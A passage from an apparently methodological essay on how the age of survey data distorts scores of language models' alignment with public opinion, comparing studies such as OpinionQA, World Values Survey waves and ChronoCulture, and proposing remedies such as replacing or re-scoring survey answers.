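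Opinion change can affect comparisons between models more than single scores. One model's misalignment can fall by the full opinion shift while another's rises by the same amount, so the difference between them can change by up to twice the shift. Suppose support for a policy was 50% in the old survey and is now 60%. Against the old answers, a model that gives the policy 45% support has a misalignment of 0.05, and one that gives it 62% has a misalignment of 0.12. Against the current answers, the first model's misalignment is 0.15 and the second's is 0.02, so their ranking reverses.

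Such reversals should be rarer in practice than the limit allows. Liu and colleagues found that models' answers closely resemble each other, and when two models differ from the public in the same direction, new survey data will raise or lower both scores together. But many published differences between models are very small. On Chinese opinion, GPT-5 scored 0.835 and Qwen2.5 0.827 when the prompt was in English and named no country. An average shift of 0.004 could reverse their order.

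*Country rankings* depend on changes in each country separately. Two countries can swap places only if their average shifts add up to at least the difference between their scores. Liu and colleagues published GPT-5's scores for ten countries, once with the questions in English and once in the language of each country's survey.

| Country | Questions in English | Questions in the national survey's language |
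|---|---|---|
| Chile | 0.905 | 0.904 |
| Argentina | 0.894 | 0.895 |
| Uruguay | 0.889 | 0.883 |
| Russia | 0.886 | 0.910 |
| Brazil | 0.883 | 0.875 |
| Germany | 0.883 | 0.880 |
| Japan | 0.874 | 0.895 |
| South Korea | 0.866 | 0.874 |
| China | 0.835 | 0.860 |
| Vietnam | 0.811 | 0.841 |

In the English results, the five countries from Argentina to Germany lie within 0.012 of each other. If average opinion had shifted by 0.006 in each of them, any two could have changed places. Opinion change is much less likely to have closed the gap between Chile and Vietnam. That would take a combined shift of 0.094, with average opinion moving away from GPT-5 in Chile and towards it in Vietnam on nearly every question.

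The last column shows that the language of the questions, like survey age, can make a ranking unreliable. Asking in the national language moved Russia from fourth place to first, with the same model and the same human answers. China and Vietnam stayed at the bottom in both versions. An evaluator can reasonably report that GPT-5 is closer to Chilean than to Vietnamese opinion, but not that it is closer to Argentine than to Russian opinion.

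Claims of partisan lean are fragile when one side's opinion has moved more than the other's. Santurkar and colleagues reported that text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 when compared with liberals and 0.683 when compared with conservatives, a difference of 0.038. An average shift of 0.02 in each group, or 0.04 in one of them, could in principle remove it. Their differences by income are even smaller, with the same model scoring 0.708 for people earning $100,000 or more and 0.692 for those earning less than $30,000.

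On a single question, opinion can easily change unevenly enough between parties to affect which one a model seems closer to. In the earlier example about government use of data, a model that exactly matched Republicans in 2023 would seem closer to Democrats if it were compared with the 2019 answers.

Reports of a partisan lean may still be right. Pew Research Center, which has run some experiments of its own, summarises the research as finding that AI has more difficulty representing Republican views than Democratic ones. Uneven changes in opinion could have created or hidden part of that difference in studies that scored the model against years-old answers, but not in studies where people answered at about the same time as the model.

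The Baltimore results are of limited help here. GPT-4.1 failed to predict which questions would divide conservatives from liberals, and old reference data can't be the reason, because the human answers came after the predictions. But conservatives and liberals differed so little on these local questions that ranking the questions by the size of the difference gave quite different results in two halves of the human sample. GPT-4.1 may have failed more because of the choice of questions than because it misjudged either group.

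A finding is safest when the difference it reports is larger than the combined shifts in opinion that could reverse it. If the difference is smaller, whether the finding holds depends on which way opinions moved, so the evaluator needs current answers from each group.

### When the score measures how evenly people are divided

The triangle inequality holds whatever produced the model's answers. A floor of 0.10 therefore means that at least 0.10 of misalignment would remain with current survey data, but a faulty way of questioning the model could account for some or all of it.

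In 2023, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed the main rival explanation, which is that scores largely reflect answer-order bias and how evenly a group's answers are spread. Of the models they tested, GPT-4 gave answers closest to the census results. But after the researchers averaged over different answer orders, even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of 25 questions.

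They then applied the same analysis to the surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Again, models tended to score higher against groups whose answers were closer to an even split. This could account for some of the best-known results in Santurkar and colleagues' study. Models without human-feedback training seemed to best match people with low incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics, whose answers in the Pew polls are the most evenly spread for their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched badly, have the least evenly spread answers for theirs. Before the researchers averaged over answer orders, three models didn't follow this tendency on the Pew polls: Llama 2 70B Chat and two Llama 3 models, which had used the most computing power in pretraining.

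If this explanation is right, it also changes how an old survey affects a score. For example, on Pew's question about confidence in scientists, a model that gives every answer 25%, whatever the question, has a misalignment of 0.234 with the public of January 2019 and 0.177 with the public of October 2025. The difference of 0.057 equals the entire opinion shift between the two dates. The model matches the 2025 public better because Americans became more evenly divided, so it seems to have up-to-date views on science even though it has none.

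Later work gives reasons to doubt that an even split explains newer models' scores, though shuffling the answer options can't rule it out. Liu and colleagues compared each model's country scores before and after shuffling and found a correlation of 0.997 for GPT-5 and at least 0.966 for every other model, so answer order had little effect on which countries scored high. But a model that always split its answers evenly would also get the same scores in any order. The similar check by Santurkar and colleagues has the same limitation.

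Saha and colleagues made a more useful comparison by scoring an even split alongside real models. On questions where opinion had hardly moved, they counted how often a prediction came within 0.10 of the survey results in both years. The six models did so in 54 to 80% of cases, and an even split did so in 8 to 11%. These figures cover only the three quarters of questions that each model knew best, which favours the models. Including all the questions reduced Llama-3.3-70B's rate from 65% to 49%, still several times the rate for an even split.

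GPT-4.1 made almost the opposite mistake in Baltimore, where its simulated residents agreed with each other too much. On the question about walking, 85% of them chose "a few times a week", compared with 16% of real residents. The average variance was 0.06 for the simulated answers and 0.10 for the human answers. Pew Research Center also lists understated disagreement as a common fault of AI estimates.

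But none of these later studies repeats the original test. Saha and colleagues asked models to state percentages for a named country, and Bafna and colleagues gave theirs hundreds of facts about each person. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues examined token probabilities, the basis of the 2023 scores. The even-split explanation is therefore unlikely for recent models that predict a specified public's answers, but it remains a serious possibility for default answers read from token probabilities.

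An overly uniform model, which puts all its probability on "a fair amount" of confidence in scientists, has a misalignment of 0.168 with the 2019 public and 0.178 with the 2025 public. The shift in opinion therefore increases this model's misalignment by 0.010, while it reduces the misalignment of an even split across the answers by 0.057. Before attributing a change in score to newer or older opinions, an evaluator should score an even split and a single fixed answer against both surveys. If either one produces the same change as the model, the evaluator can't tell from the comparison whether the model reflects current opinions or just spreads or concentrates its answers.

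## Testing whether models match newer waves better than older ones

If a model's answers reflect recent opinion and only the survey is out of date, the answers should match a later wave better. The improvement should be largest on questions where opinion changed most and close to zero where it stayed the same. An evaluator can test this by scoring one set of model answers against two waves that share the same questions.

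Suppose support for a policy rose from 40% to 60% between the waves, an opinion shift of 0.20.

| Model's figure for support | Misalignment with older wave | Misalignment with newer wave | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.00 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Because the improvement can't exceed the opinion shift, an evaluator should report the two together. An improvement of 0.02 is nearly the maximum if opinion shifted by 0.025, but it is very small if opinion shifted by 0.20. The evaluator should also report the remaining misalignment. If opinion rises to 60%, models at 60% and 90% improve by the same amount, but only the model at 60% matches the current public.

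### A better fit with the latest World Values Survey

As predicted, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 both matched wave 7 of the World Values Survey better than waves 5 and 6. They scored models against each wave, using the 75 opinion questions that all three waves share. The surveys were conducted from 2005 to 2022. Adding wave 4 would have left only 48 shared questions.

The size of the effect is unclear, because the paper shows the scores for each wave only in graphs. It also doesn't report how much opinion changed on the 75 questions, or whether the improvement came from the questions where opinion changed.

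The choice of countries is a bigger problem. Liu and colleagues averaged the answers of all countries into one "average human" distribution and scored how well it matched each country's answers. They kept a country only if the model's score for it was within 0.02 of the average human's score.

| Country or region | Models for which it passed the filter |
|---|---|
| Japan | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 |
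| Uruguay | GPT-5, GPT-4, Qwen2.5 |
| South Korea | GPT-5, Qwen2.5 |
| Hong Kong | GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Argentina and Taiwan | GPT-5 |
| United States | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Qwen2.5 |
| Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand | DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4, Qwen2.5, Llama 3 |

GPT-5's result therefore comes from six of the 66 countries and regions in wave 7. Liu and colleagues left three other models out of the comparison because fewer than five countries passed the filter for each of them.

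The filter uses scores from wave 7, the same wave that then came out best. Models score below the average human in most countries, so a country usually needs an unusually good wave 7 score to pass. Suppose a model scores 0.87 on average in every wave, but between waves 6 and 7 its score rises by 0.02 in half of the countries and falls by 0.02 in the other half. An evaluator who selects countries by their wave 7 scores will mostly keep those where the score rose, and will find an increase even though the average across all the countries stayed the same.

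The scores also varied less in wave 7 than in earlier waves, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of better coverage of recent opinion. The filter would also tend to reduce the variation in wave 7, because it removes countries where the model's wave 7 score is far from the benchmark.

The bias may be small, because the filter doesn't simply keep the highest scores. Among the ten countries with published figures, Chile had GPT-5's highest score (0.905) but did not pass, presumably because Chilean opinion is even closer to the human average. South Korea passed with 0.866. A fairer test would keep every country that took part in all three waves. Selecting countries by their wave 5 scores would bias the test in the opposite direction, so a better fit with wave 7 would then be convincing.

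Liu and colleagues also don't report how an even split of answers would score against each wave, so some of the improvement could come from the public becoming more divided.

### Which year do undated predictions resemble?

Saha and colleagues got a less encouraging result with ChronoCulture. They asked six models what percentage of people in a named country would choose each answer, first without giving a year and then for an older and a newer survey year. For each model, they kept only the 75% of question-and-country combinations it predicted best without a year, so that poor predictions about a country in general wouldn't be mistaken for a failure to track change.

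When the prompt named no year, the predictions were closest to the newest available survey in 46 to 48% of cases. Many questions have three or more survey years, and for those a random choice would pick the newest less than half the time, so this rate alone doesn't show that models favor older opinion. Saha and colleagues published the comparison with chance for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Survey years available | Closest year | Llama-3.3-70B | Random choice |
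|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Newest | 54.6% | 50.0% |
| Two | Oldest | 45.4% | 50.0% |
| Three or more | Newest | 36.3% | 30.9% |
| Three or more | One in between | 34.6% | 38.1% |
| Three or more | Oldest | 29.1% | 30.9% |

Llama's overall figure of 45.9% implies that about 52% of the combinations have exactly two survey years. A random choice would therefore pick the newest year about 41% of the time. This chance rate should be almost the same for the other five models, because Saha and colleagues kept the same proportion of questions with two years, three years and so on for each model. All six models therefore match the newest survey best more often than chance, but by only five to seven percentage points.

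These counts understate any tendency of models to match recent opinion more closely, because they include questions on which opinion hardly changed. If the 2010 and 2020 surveys gave almost identical results on a question, sampling noise largely determines which is closer to the model's prediction.

### Predictions for questions where opinion moved

Saha and colleagues count a prediction for a named year as accurate if it is within 0.10 of the real answer. The next table shows how often they found these predictions accurate for pairs of surveys between which opinion on a question shifted by at least 0.20.

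| Model | Accurate for both years | Accurate for the newer year only | Accurate for the older year only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.5% | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7% | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 19.5% | 38.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 10.4% | 35.9% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 18.5% | 32.9% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9.7% | 39.6% | 29.9% |

On questions where opinion moved a long way, all six models were accurate for the newer year alone more often than for the older year alone. The difference ranges from 1.5 percentage points for Llama to 14.4 for GPT-4o. On questions with stable answers, it ranges from 1.6 to 4.7 points. Five of the six models show the predicted pattern, in which the newer survey has a larger advantage where opinion moved more.

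But the models did not distinguish well between the two years. Their predictions for both years usually resembled the same year's answers. Where opinion had shifted by more than 0.03, both predictions were closer to their own years' answers in only 9 to 15% of cases. For shifts of at least 0.20, that share rose to 19 to 30%.

The models also predicted too little change. For shifts of at least 0.20, they gave identical predictions for both years in 10 to 33% of cases. When the predictions differed, the median predicted change was 26 to 40% of the real change. The direction was usually right, with a median of 0.84 to 0.92 on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction).

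A model that gave the same answer for both years would do better on stable questions and worse on changing ones. Saha and colleagues checked this by using each model's undated prediction for both years. The undated prediction was accurate for both in 64 to 88% of stable pairs, more often than the predictions for named years. For shifts above 0.20 it was never accurate for both, because no answer can be within 0.10 of two distributions that are more than 0.20 apart.

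The dated predictions did worse on stable questions because models often predicted changes that hadn't happened. In 30 to 36% of stable pairs, the two predictions differed by more than 0.03.

Results also varied by subject. When opinion had shifted by at least 0.10, models predicted the right direction in 94% of cases for questions about family, but in only 45 to 52% for questions about democracy, social inequality and work. In many of the remaining cases they predicted no change. On democracy, predictions were accurate for both years in 71% of stable pairs and 17% of pairs with shifts of at least 0.10. A model can therefore estimate political opinion well at one date and still miss how it has changed. This is a particular concern for OpinionQA because so many of its questions are political.

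### Does naming the year help?

Adding a year to the prompt made little difference on average. It brought the prediction closer to that year's survey in 20 to 44% of cases and moved it further away in a similar share. The prediction didn't change in 11 to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the year.

When opinion had shifted by at least 0.20, naming the older year reduced the average error by 0.030 to 0.046, and all six models improved. Naming the newer year changed the average error by less than 0.005 in either direction.

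This difference is further evidence that undated predictions are closer to recent opinion than to older opinion where opinion has moved a long way. If they were midway between the two surveys, naming either year should help about equally. But the difference doesn't show that undated predictions match recent opinion. When the prompt named the newer year, only 44 to 58% of predictions were accurate after a shift this large, so the models may have had too little information about recent opinion to improve on their undated predictions.

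Evaluators should be cautious about small effects of naming a year, because other changes to a prompt can matter more. When Saha and colleagues reworded the instructions to Llama but kept the year and the survey question the same, its predictions moved by 0.06 to 0.07 on average. Repeating an identical prompt moved them by only 0.003. The main patterns held after the rewording, but if a study changed the instructions along with the year, evaluators could easily mistake one effect for the other.

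Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, also found that naming the year had little effect. They used the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces a country's survey answers to two scores, one for traditional versus secular values and one for survival versus self-expression values. They measured how far four models' answers placed each of 40 countries from its real position on the map.

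| Model | Prompt names neither | Prompt names the country | Prompt names the country and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.532 | 0.153 | 0.151 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.493 | 0.177 | 0.182 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.550 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.616 | 0.238 | 0.231 |

These distances are in the map's own standardised units, so they aren't comparable with misalignment. Naming the country reduced the distances by more than 60% for every model. Adding the year changed them by less than 0.01, well within the margin of error, and slightly increased the distance for Claude Opus 4.8.

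The models also exaggerated small changes. Four countries had hardly moved on the map, by an average of 0.097, but the models predicted movements of between 0.113 and 0.170. Saha and colleagues say the study found that models captured only part of the actual change, which agrees with their own results.

### Why the two wave comparisons seem to disagree

Liu and colleagues concluded that models fit recent opinion best, while Saha and colleagues emphasised that undated predictions often resemble older surveys. Both can be right, because Liu and colleagues averaged alignment scores and Saha and colleagues counted how often each year was closest. Unlike a count, which treats every question equally, an average gives more weight to questions with large differences. The invented results below show how much the two methods' conclusions can differ.

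| Question | Misalignment with older wave | Misalignment with newer wave | Closer wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.09 | Older |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Older |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.12 | Older |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.08 | Older |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.06 | Newer |
| Average | 0.102 | 0.082 | Newer |

The older wave is closer to the model's answers on four questions out of five, but the newer wave has the better average score. The average is more useful for estimating how much of a model's misalignment comes from old data, because misalignment is itself an average. The count better indicates whether the model's answer to any one question is likely to be out of date.

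The two studies also used different prompts. Liu and colleagues' standard prompt names neither a country nor a year, so they compared one set of answers with every country. Daryani and colleagues found that such answers are far from most countries' real positions. This error about place is much larger than the effect of time, which makes differences between waves hard to detect. The prompts in ChronoCulture name the country, which removes much of that error.

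The filters differ as well. Saha and colleagues kept a question if the undated prediction was close to any of the available surveys, whatever its year, so their filter doesn't favour the newest one. Removing the filter raised the share of Llama's predictions closest to the newest survey only from 45.9% to 46.9%.

Geography could also contribute to the disagreement. In the World Values Survey part of ChronoCulture, models were about equally accurate for Western countries, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa when opinion was stable. When opinion shifted by at least 0.10, they were accurate for both years in 35% of cases in Western countries, 19% in sub-Saharan Africa and 16% in the Middle East and North Africa. Most of the countries that passed Liu and colleagues' filter for DeepSeek-R1 are Western, so any preference for recent opinion in their results may not extend to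 the rest of the world.

In both studies, models seem to lean slightly towards newer opinion. This lean is much weaker than it would be if models matched current opinion and the age of the surveys caused most of their misalignment.

### Surveys from before and after the training cutoff

If a model's answers follow public opinion up to its training cutoff, they should fit surveys from before that date better than later ones.

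Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tested this with a yearly survey of people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, published results for 2017 to 2019 and 2021 to 2025. The researchers asked seven models to estimate each year's percentages, and repeated every request ten times. They included GPT-3.5 Turbo because its training data ends in 2021, in the middle of the series.

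The models fitted the real answers poorly in every year. The fit was no better before their approximate cutoffs than after, and it varied little and irregularly from year to year. Each model gave similar percentages every time the researchers repeated a request, so random variation doesn't explain the poor fit. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models neither followed changes in the profession nor showed signs of having memorised the results.

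This is good evidence that newer survey data would not have given these models good scores. It is much weaker evidence about whether a cutoff matters in general. A model that fits badly before its cutoff has little accuracy to lose afterwards, so the test was unlikely to detect a decline. The survey is also about tools, staffing and working practices in one profession. A model trained on public debate could have much better information about attitudes to abortion or immigration.

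Two studies of American political opinion cover a more relevant subject, but neither compares the same questions before and after a cutoff. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested GPT-4o mini on 84 questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. The model estimated the percentage giving each answer in 20 groups defined by ideology, race and gender, with an average error of 0.090 on a normalised Wasserstein scale. The error was 0.107 higher when the model instead answered repeatedly as a member of each group.

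The model's training cutoff was October 2023, about a year after people answered the survey, so opinions had little time to change. An error of 0.090 can therefore arise with almost no gap between the survey and the cutoff. This makes it harder to attribute errors of similar size in other studies to old data.

The same study could test the cutoff directly, because the researchers plan to apply their method to the 2024 survey, released in April 2025. GPT-4o mini's cutoff falls between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. If the model's fit worsened from 2022 to 2024 on repeated items whose answers had changed, but not on stable ones, that would suggest that its answers follow opinion only up to its cutoff.

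The other study, *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026), examined predictions that researchers had collected from language models almost daily during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The researchers had asked the models what percentage of voters would have a favourable opinion of each candidate in the exit polls. The study compared the answers with five polls from July to October 2024.

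All nine model versions tested on Kamala Harris's favourability overestimated it, by 10 to 40 percentage points. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it well above 80%, although the polls were nearly evenly divided. For Donald Trump, the errors were mostly 5 to 10 points, and were too high or too low depending on the poll.

The study doesn't give the models' training cutoffs, but GPT-4o's was October 2023, before all five polls. Old information is still a poor explanation for GPT-4o's error about Harris. Her ratings were lower in 2023 than in autumn 2024, so a model that repeated the earlier polls would have put her ratings too low.

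Model versions with web search changed their answers more often but were not consistently more accurate. Some versions without it gave the same answer for days, and GPT-4o never changed its estimate for Trump. Parikh and colleagues suggest that training data about Harris was scarcer and less representative than data about Trump, who had been prominent in politics for a decade. If so, the models' errors came more from which opinions were in the training data than from when people expressed them.

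### When survey results are in the training data

Memorised survey results can distort a comparison between waves. Results from older waves have had more time to spread through papers, news articles and textbooks, so a model could fit an old wave well by reproducing them, even if the rest of its training data reflected newer opinion. An evaluator would then wrongly conclude that its answers were out of date.

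Memorisation can also make a model match a newer wave better. The first combined results from wave 7 came out in 2020, before the training cutoffs of GPT-5 and the other recent models that Liu and colleagues tested. These models' better fit with wave 7 could come partly from memorising those results rather than from general knowledge of recent opinion.

ChronoCulture provides some evidence that the models it tested had not memorised many of the detailed survey results by country and year. If they could recall particular surveys, naming the country and year should have helped them do so. Saha and colleagues found that it rarely helped, and that predictions for two different years usually resembled the same survey. Models may have memorised more of other surveys, as Claude Fable 5.2's exceptional accuracy on the General Social Survey suggests.

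In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) tried to test directly for memorisation. They used a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, conducted in 2021 and 2022. The survey asked whether people would give 1% of their household income each month to fight global warming, and what share of their compatriots they thought would do so. Worldwide, 69% were willing, but people believed only 43% were. Powdthavee and Geiger asked four models to predict the average estimate of compatriots' willingness in each country.

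They ran three kinds of experiment to see whether the models worked out their predictions or recalled them.

1. They began with only the country's name, then added information about its people, economy and climate, and the share who were willing to contribute.
2. They removed one kind of information at a time from the full prompt.
3. They replaced some of the information with false values, for example by giving a country's data under another country's name or describing a willing population as unwilling.

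If a model recalled the survey results, its predictions should depend only on the country's name, whereas predictions worked out from the other information should change with that information. The next table shows the average error in the first experiment, in percentage points.

| Model | Training cutoff | Country's name only | Name and share willing to contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | 8.99 | 13.82 |
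| Claude 3.5 Haiku | July 2024 | 7.56 | 5.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | August 2024 | 8.12 | 5.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 13.00 | 14.89 |

Claude and Llama used the share of willing people to improve their predictions. Removing it from the full prompt increased Claude's error by 1.5 points and Llama's by 2.2. Giving a country's data under a different name changed the error by less than one point for every model, so accuracy did not depend on recognising the country. Powdthavee and Geiger conclude that the models mainly worked out their predictions, but accept that they can't fully rule out recall.

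Their results for Claude are more ambiguous than that conclusion suggests. When the researchers reversed the information about willingness, GPT-4o mini's error rose by 5.3 points, but Claude's rose by only 0.8, which was not statistically significant. By the researchers' reasoning, a model that stays accurate when it receives false data may be relying on memory. Claude was also the most accurate model overall.

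The false-data experiments are also limited because they used the full prompt, which contained enough information for a model to make a reasonable estimate without remembering anything. Most studies of models' values provide no such information. The closest equivalent here is the prompt with only a country's name, but results from that prompt can't show whether a model recalled the survey or used general knowledge of the country.

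The training cutoffs allow a rough additional check. Powdthavee and Geiger's methods section gives GPT-4o mini's cutoff as October 2023, although their discussion lists it among the models trained after the results came out. The paper on the survey came out in February 2024 and the country results went online that April, so GPT-4o mini probably couldn't have learned the results in pretraining. Given only the country's name, it was nearly as accurate as Claude and Llama and clearly more accurate than Gemini, which had the latest cutoff. The models differ in many other ways, but this is some evidence that they didn't need to have seen the results to predict them this well.

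Researchers can rule out memorisation completely only by recording a model's predictions before the fieldwork begins, as in the Baltimore study. This is impossible for old surveys, so the nearest alternative for the questions in OpinionQA is to repeat them in a new survey and test a model whose training cutoff is before the new survey.

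## Reducing the gap or correcting for it

An evaluator with an outdated survey can replace the human answers, correct for their age, or change what the model is asked. The table lists six remedies, roughly in order of preference. New fieldwork gives the best evidence and comes last only because it costs the most.

| Remedy | Data needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old answers | A newer survey of the same population | Low, since most data are free | The questions or countries change along with the date |
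| Score repeated items at both dates | Two surveys with identical questions | Low | The repeated items are unlike the rest |
| Report slow-moving and fast-moving questions separately | At least two surveys per question | Low | The evaluator drops the fast-moving ones |
| Estimate current opinion from trends | Several past surveys | Moderate | A sudden event breaks the trend |
| Name the survey's year in the prompt | The year of each question | Almost none | The model ignores the year |
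| Commission new fieldwork | New respondents | High | The new survey's methods differ from the old one's |

### Replace the old answers

For most studies, the best remedy is a newer survey of the same population. The evaluator finds the survey closest to the target date, calculates the weighted share for each answer and asks every model in the comparison the new questions. Older models need new scores too, because scores on different questions aren't comparable.

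American data are easy to find. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Datasets* lists the waves whose individual answers anyone can download. The list ends with Wave 163, from February 2025, more than three years after the last poll in OpinionQA. Pew has already run much later waves. According to its *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026), 10,091 people answered Wave 193 between 4 and 17 May 2026. Evaluators who score models against smaller groups may therefore have to use an older wave.

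SubPOP is a ready-made collection of newer Pew questions, which Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* to train models to predict survey answers. Its training set has 3,229 questions from 53 Pew waves that are not in OpinionQA. The paper gives the range as Waves 61 to 132 (February 2020 to August 2023), but the 53 waves it lists run from Wave 68 to Wave 131, which Pew fielded between 4 June 2020 and 23 July 2023. Weighted by the number of questions, the average answer dates from January 2022, three years after the average in OpinionQA.

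Suh and colleagues trained models on these newer answers and tested them on about 500 OpinionQA questions. Training reduced the average distance between Llama-3-70B's answers and those of 22 American groups from 0.138 to 0.094. Any change in opinion between the two sets of surveys counted against the trained model, so the test's age is more likely to have reduced the measured improvement than increased it. To update OpinionQA, an evaluator would use SubPOP's answers as the reference distribution rather than as training data, and only for models not trained on them.

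Anyone looking for repeated items in SubPOP should go back to Pew's wording, because the researchers had GPT-4o reword questions that made little sense outside the original questionnaire. They should also check whom each wave surveyed, since some covered only part of the public, such as Wave 113 (Latinos) and Wave 115 (parents).

SubPOP also tests on 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey. The trained Llama-3-70B was 0.096 from those answers, about as far as from OpinionQA's, although the 2022 survey falls within the period of its training data. If the age of the survey data caused most of the remaining error, the 2022 result should have been clearly better. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and the 2022 questions were harder by one measure. An even split across the answer options was 0.208 from the human answers, compared with 0.178 on OpinionQA.

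The General Social Survey has drawbacks as a replacement. Kim and Lee report that its response rate was 17% in 2021, compared with an average of 72%, and that the pandemic forced a change in how people took part. Some recent models also seem to have memorised its results. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets on human behaviour, left the survey out because of licensing restrictions.

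For comparisons between countries, the International Social Survey Programme has newer answers than wave 7 of the World Values Survey. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, published in August 2026, repeated its wave 7 analysis on 270 of the programme's questions about the environment (2020), health (2021), gender (2022) and identity (2023).

The main patterns were the same on wave 7 and the newer surveys. Accuracy, measured as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, differed between countries, and the most accurate model was not the most consistent across them. Giving models more information about a group usually helped, while training on human preferences brought no consistent improvement. Accuracy ranged from 0.538 to 0.739 across nine models on wave 7 and from 0.470 to 0.737 on the newer surveys.

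The best and worst scores were therefore no better with newer answers. This is some evidence against blaming old data, but the replication also asked about different subjects and covered 20 countries instead of 59, with more than half of them in Europe and none in Latin America. A cleaner test would compare scores for the same 20 countries on questions that appear in both surveys.

Regional surveys can fill some of the gaps. Hu and colleagues use the 2023 Latinobarómetro, with 19,205 interviews in 18 Latin American countries, and Round 9 of Afrobarometer, with at least 1,200 people in each of 39 African countries. An evaluator who combines them can use newer data for more countries, but differences between continents may then come from differences between questionnaires.

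### Score repeated items at both dates

Replacing the whole survey prevents direct comparison with earlier studies. If some of the original questions have been asked again, the evaluator can still make that comparison by scoring the same model answers against both the old and the new survey responses and reporting both results.

Later Pew waves on the same subjects are the obvious place to look for repeated items in OpinionQA.

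| OpinionQA poll | Later wave on a similar subject | Years between |
|---|---|---|
| W36, gender and leadership | W131, July 2023 | 5.1 |
| W42, trust in science | W123, March 2023 | 4.2 |
| W43, race | W126, April 2023 | 4.2 |
| W49, privacy | W127, May 2023 | 3.9 |
| W50, relationships and family | W126, April 2023 | 3.8 |
| W82, global attitudes | W145, April 2024 | 3.2 |

Two surveys on the same subject may not ask the same questions. Software can narrow the search for matching questions by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measuring how similar two lists are. Suh and colleagues inspected closely matched pairs from SubPOP and OpinionQA and found that a similarity threshold of 0.87 caught every pair with the same meaning. They set it low enough that it also lets in false matches, so a person still has to read each pair and compare the answer options.

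Both sets of answers should come from the same survey organisation. Kim and Lee used a similar search, followed by a check with Gemini 2.5 Pro, to match General Social Survey questions with other organisations' polls in the Roper Center's archive. In 579 cases, both sources had asked a matched question in the same year. Although opinions had no more than a few months to change between the two, the shares of people giving a positive answer differed by 11.2 percentage points on average, nearly three times the average opinion shift of 0.041 on the ten repeated Pew questions.

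The evaluator must then check whether the repeated items represent the full set.

1. Compare the model's misalignment with the old answers on the repeated items and on all the others.
2. Compare the two sets' subjects, field dates and numbers of answer options.
3. Compare how evenly people's answers are divided, since this alone can raise or lower a model's score.

Suppose pollsters repeated 100 of 500 questions. The model's average misalignment with the old answers is 0.14 on those 100 and 0.20 on the other 400, and misalignment varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the difference is

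$$0.10 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{400}} = 0.011$$

The gap of 0.06 is more than five times as large, so the repeated items are not a fair sample. The evaluator could weight them so that each subject counts as much as it does in the full set, then run the comparison again. If the gap remains, the new score applies only to the repeated items.

Passing this check doesn't prove that opinion moved equally far on the other questions. Pollsters sometimes repeat a question because of a recent controversy, so opinion could easily have moved more on repeated questions than on the rest.

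### Report slow-moving and fast-moving questions separately

An average over all the questions can hide that a model does well where opinion is stable and badly where it is changing. To show the difference, the evaluator measures the opinion shift for each question, sorts the questions into bands by the size of the shift, and reports the misalignment in each band. The bands that Saha and colleagues used (up to 0.03, up to 0.10, and larger) are a reasonable default. Where possible, the evaluator should sort the questions using an earlier pair of surveys, because sampling noise makes opinion on some questions look stable in any one pair when it is changing.

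Dropping the questions on which opinion changes quickly may not make the rest a clean test. The next table shows how dropping them would affect the scores of two invented models, one that gives the answers of 2019 and one that follows current opinion. Both are scored against a current survey.

| | Model with 2019 opinions | Model with current opinions |
|---|---|---|
| 80 slow-moving questions | 0.10 | 0.10 |
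| 20 fast-moving questions | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| All 100 questions | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Without the fast-moving questions the models tie at 0.10. The evaluator has discarded the only evidence about whether either model is out of date.

Dropping questions can also favour one kind of model. Hu and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions predict best where most people agree, while untuned models predict best where people are divided. If most people agree on most of the stable questions in a dataset, a test restricted to those questions will favour tuned models for reasons unrelated to the survey's age.

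### Estimate current opinion from trends

When no recent survey includes a question, the evaluator can estimate what people would say now. The simplest way is to fit a line through past results and extend it to the target date. This takes at least two surveys, but 60% of the General Social Survey questions in Kim and Lee's data appear only once, and another 17% only twice.

Kim and Lee's method can work from a single survey because it uses information from other questions. They trained it on 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 questions, collected between 1972 and 2021.

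1. They reduce every question to two answers, such as agree and disagree.
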